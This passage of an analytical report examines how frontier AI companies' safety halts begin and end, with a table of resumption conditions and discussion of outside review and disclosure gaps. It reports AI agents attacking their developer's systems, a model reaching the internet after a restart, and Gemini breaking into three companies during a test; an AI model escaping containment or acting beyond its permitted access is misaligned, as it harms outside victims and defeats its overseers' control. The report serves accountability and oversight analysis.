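The pattern also fits the worry about optimism. People who expect their safeguards to work have little reason to stop until the safeguards fail, and a break-in with an outside victim is harder to explain away than a test score. Companies did stop in such cases and accepted delays. That is some comfort if the first failures are small, but stopping after a failure would not help if the first serious incident were a catastrophe, which capability thresholds exist to prevent.

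GPT-6.1 Astra is the best counterexample in the list, because OpenAI withheld a valuable model before it reached the public, after its own researchers objected. Astra's restrictions in August are a second counterexample, though the recent attack makes them harder to interpret. Both cases suggest that staff and tests can stop work before a disaster, but they don't show that this would happen if the necessary halt were very long.

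### How the halts end

No company has reported needing an outsider's approval to restart. The table lists the conditions for resuming that companies have stated.

| Halt | Condition for resuming | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Advisers checked OpenAI's account of the attack |
| Astra work paused on 7 August | Each piece of work meets the new security requirements | OpenAI planned outside tests of Astra's abilities |
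| OpenAI's large run | New safety and security requirements in place | None reported |
| OpenAI's September pause | Repairs after attacks by its own agents | None reported before the restart |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Meeting OpenAI's "safety standards" | None reported |
| Anthropic's release hold | Better classifiers against misuse | Embedded evaluators, with no published power to prevent release |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic is "satisfied" | The same evaluators, with no published power over training |

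The September incident is the clearest evidence on whether these decisions were sound. OpenAI had hardened its systems, judged them ready and restarted, and within weeks a model reached the internet. The cause may have been optimism, or an ordinary mistake of the kind found in any large computer system, which an independent team might also have missed. But OpenAI was evidently too confident in its network.

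OpenAI had more evidence for its next restart, because its agents had spent the pause attacking the repaired systems. But the number of flaws a search finds does not show how many it missed. A second, independent search would help estimate that. If one team finds 10 flaws and another finds 8, with 4 on both lists, the first team found half of the second team's flaws. If it also found about half of all the flaws, the total is about 20 (10 × 8 ÷ 4). The teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

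After METR and Redwood Research completed their pilot review, OpenAI told them that it had repaired all the weaknesses they had found that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI could easily have written a condition that required their confirmation before training resumed, though it might have lengthened the pause.

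### What the public record leaves out

All of these counts rely on what companies chose or were required to disclose. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The public learned from testimony in a lawsuit that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed two releases. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but the public knows of only a handful of halts.

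A halt is more likely to become public if it follows an incident with outside victims than if it follows an internal test. Suppose companies halted work 20 times in a year, ten times after incidents and ten because a test result had crossed a preset limit. If nine of the first group became public and only one of the second, incidents would seem to cause 90% of halts, although the true share was half. Preset triggers may therefore halt work more often than they appear to in the list of eleven.

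The public list of halts could also make the rules look more effective than they are. It contains no cases in which a rule failed completely, because a company has little reason to announce that it carried on after a model crossed a limit. Companies do have a reason to publicise their restraint. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, agreed that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but added that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

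A better record would list every time a model reached a trigger, including the times the company continued, with the date, the decision and who made it. Embedded evaluators could check the list against internal test results. Until companies keep such a list and let outsiders see it, nobody can calculate how often their halt rules work.
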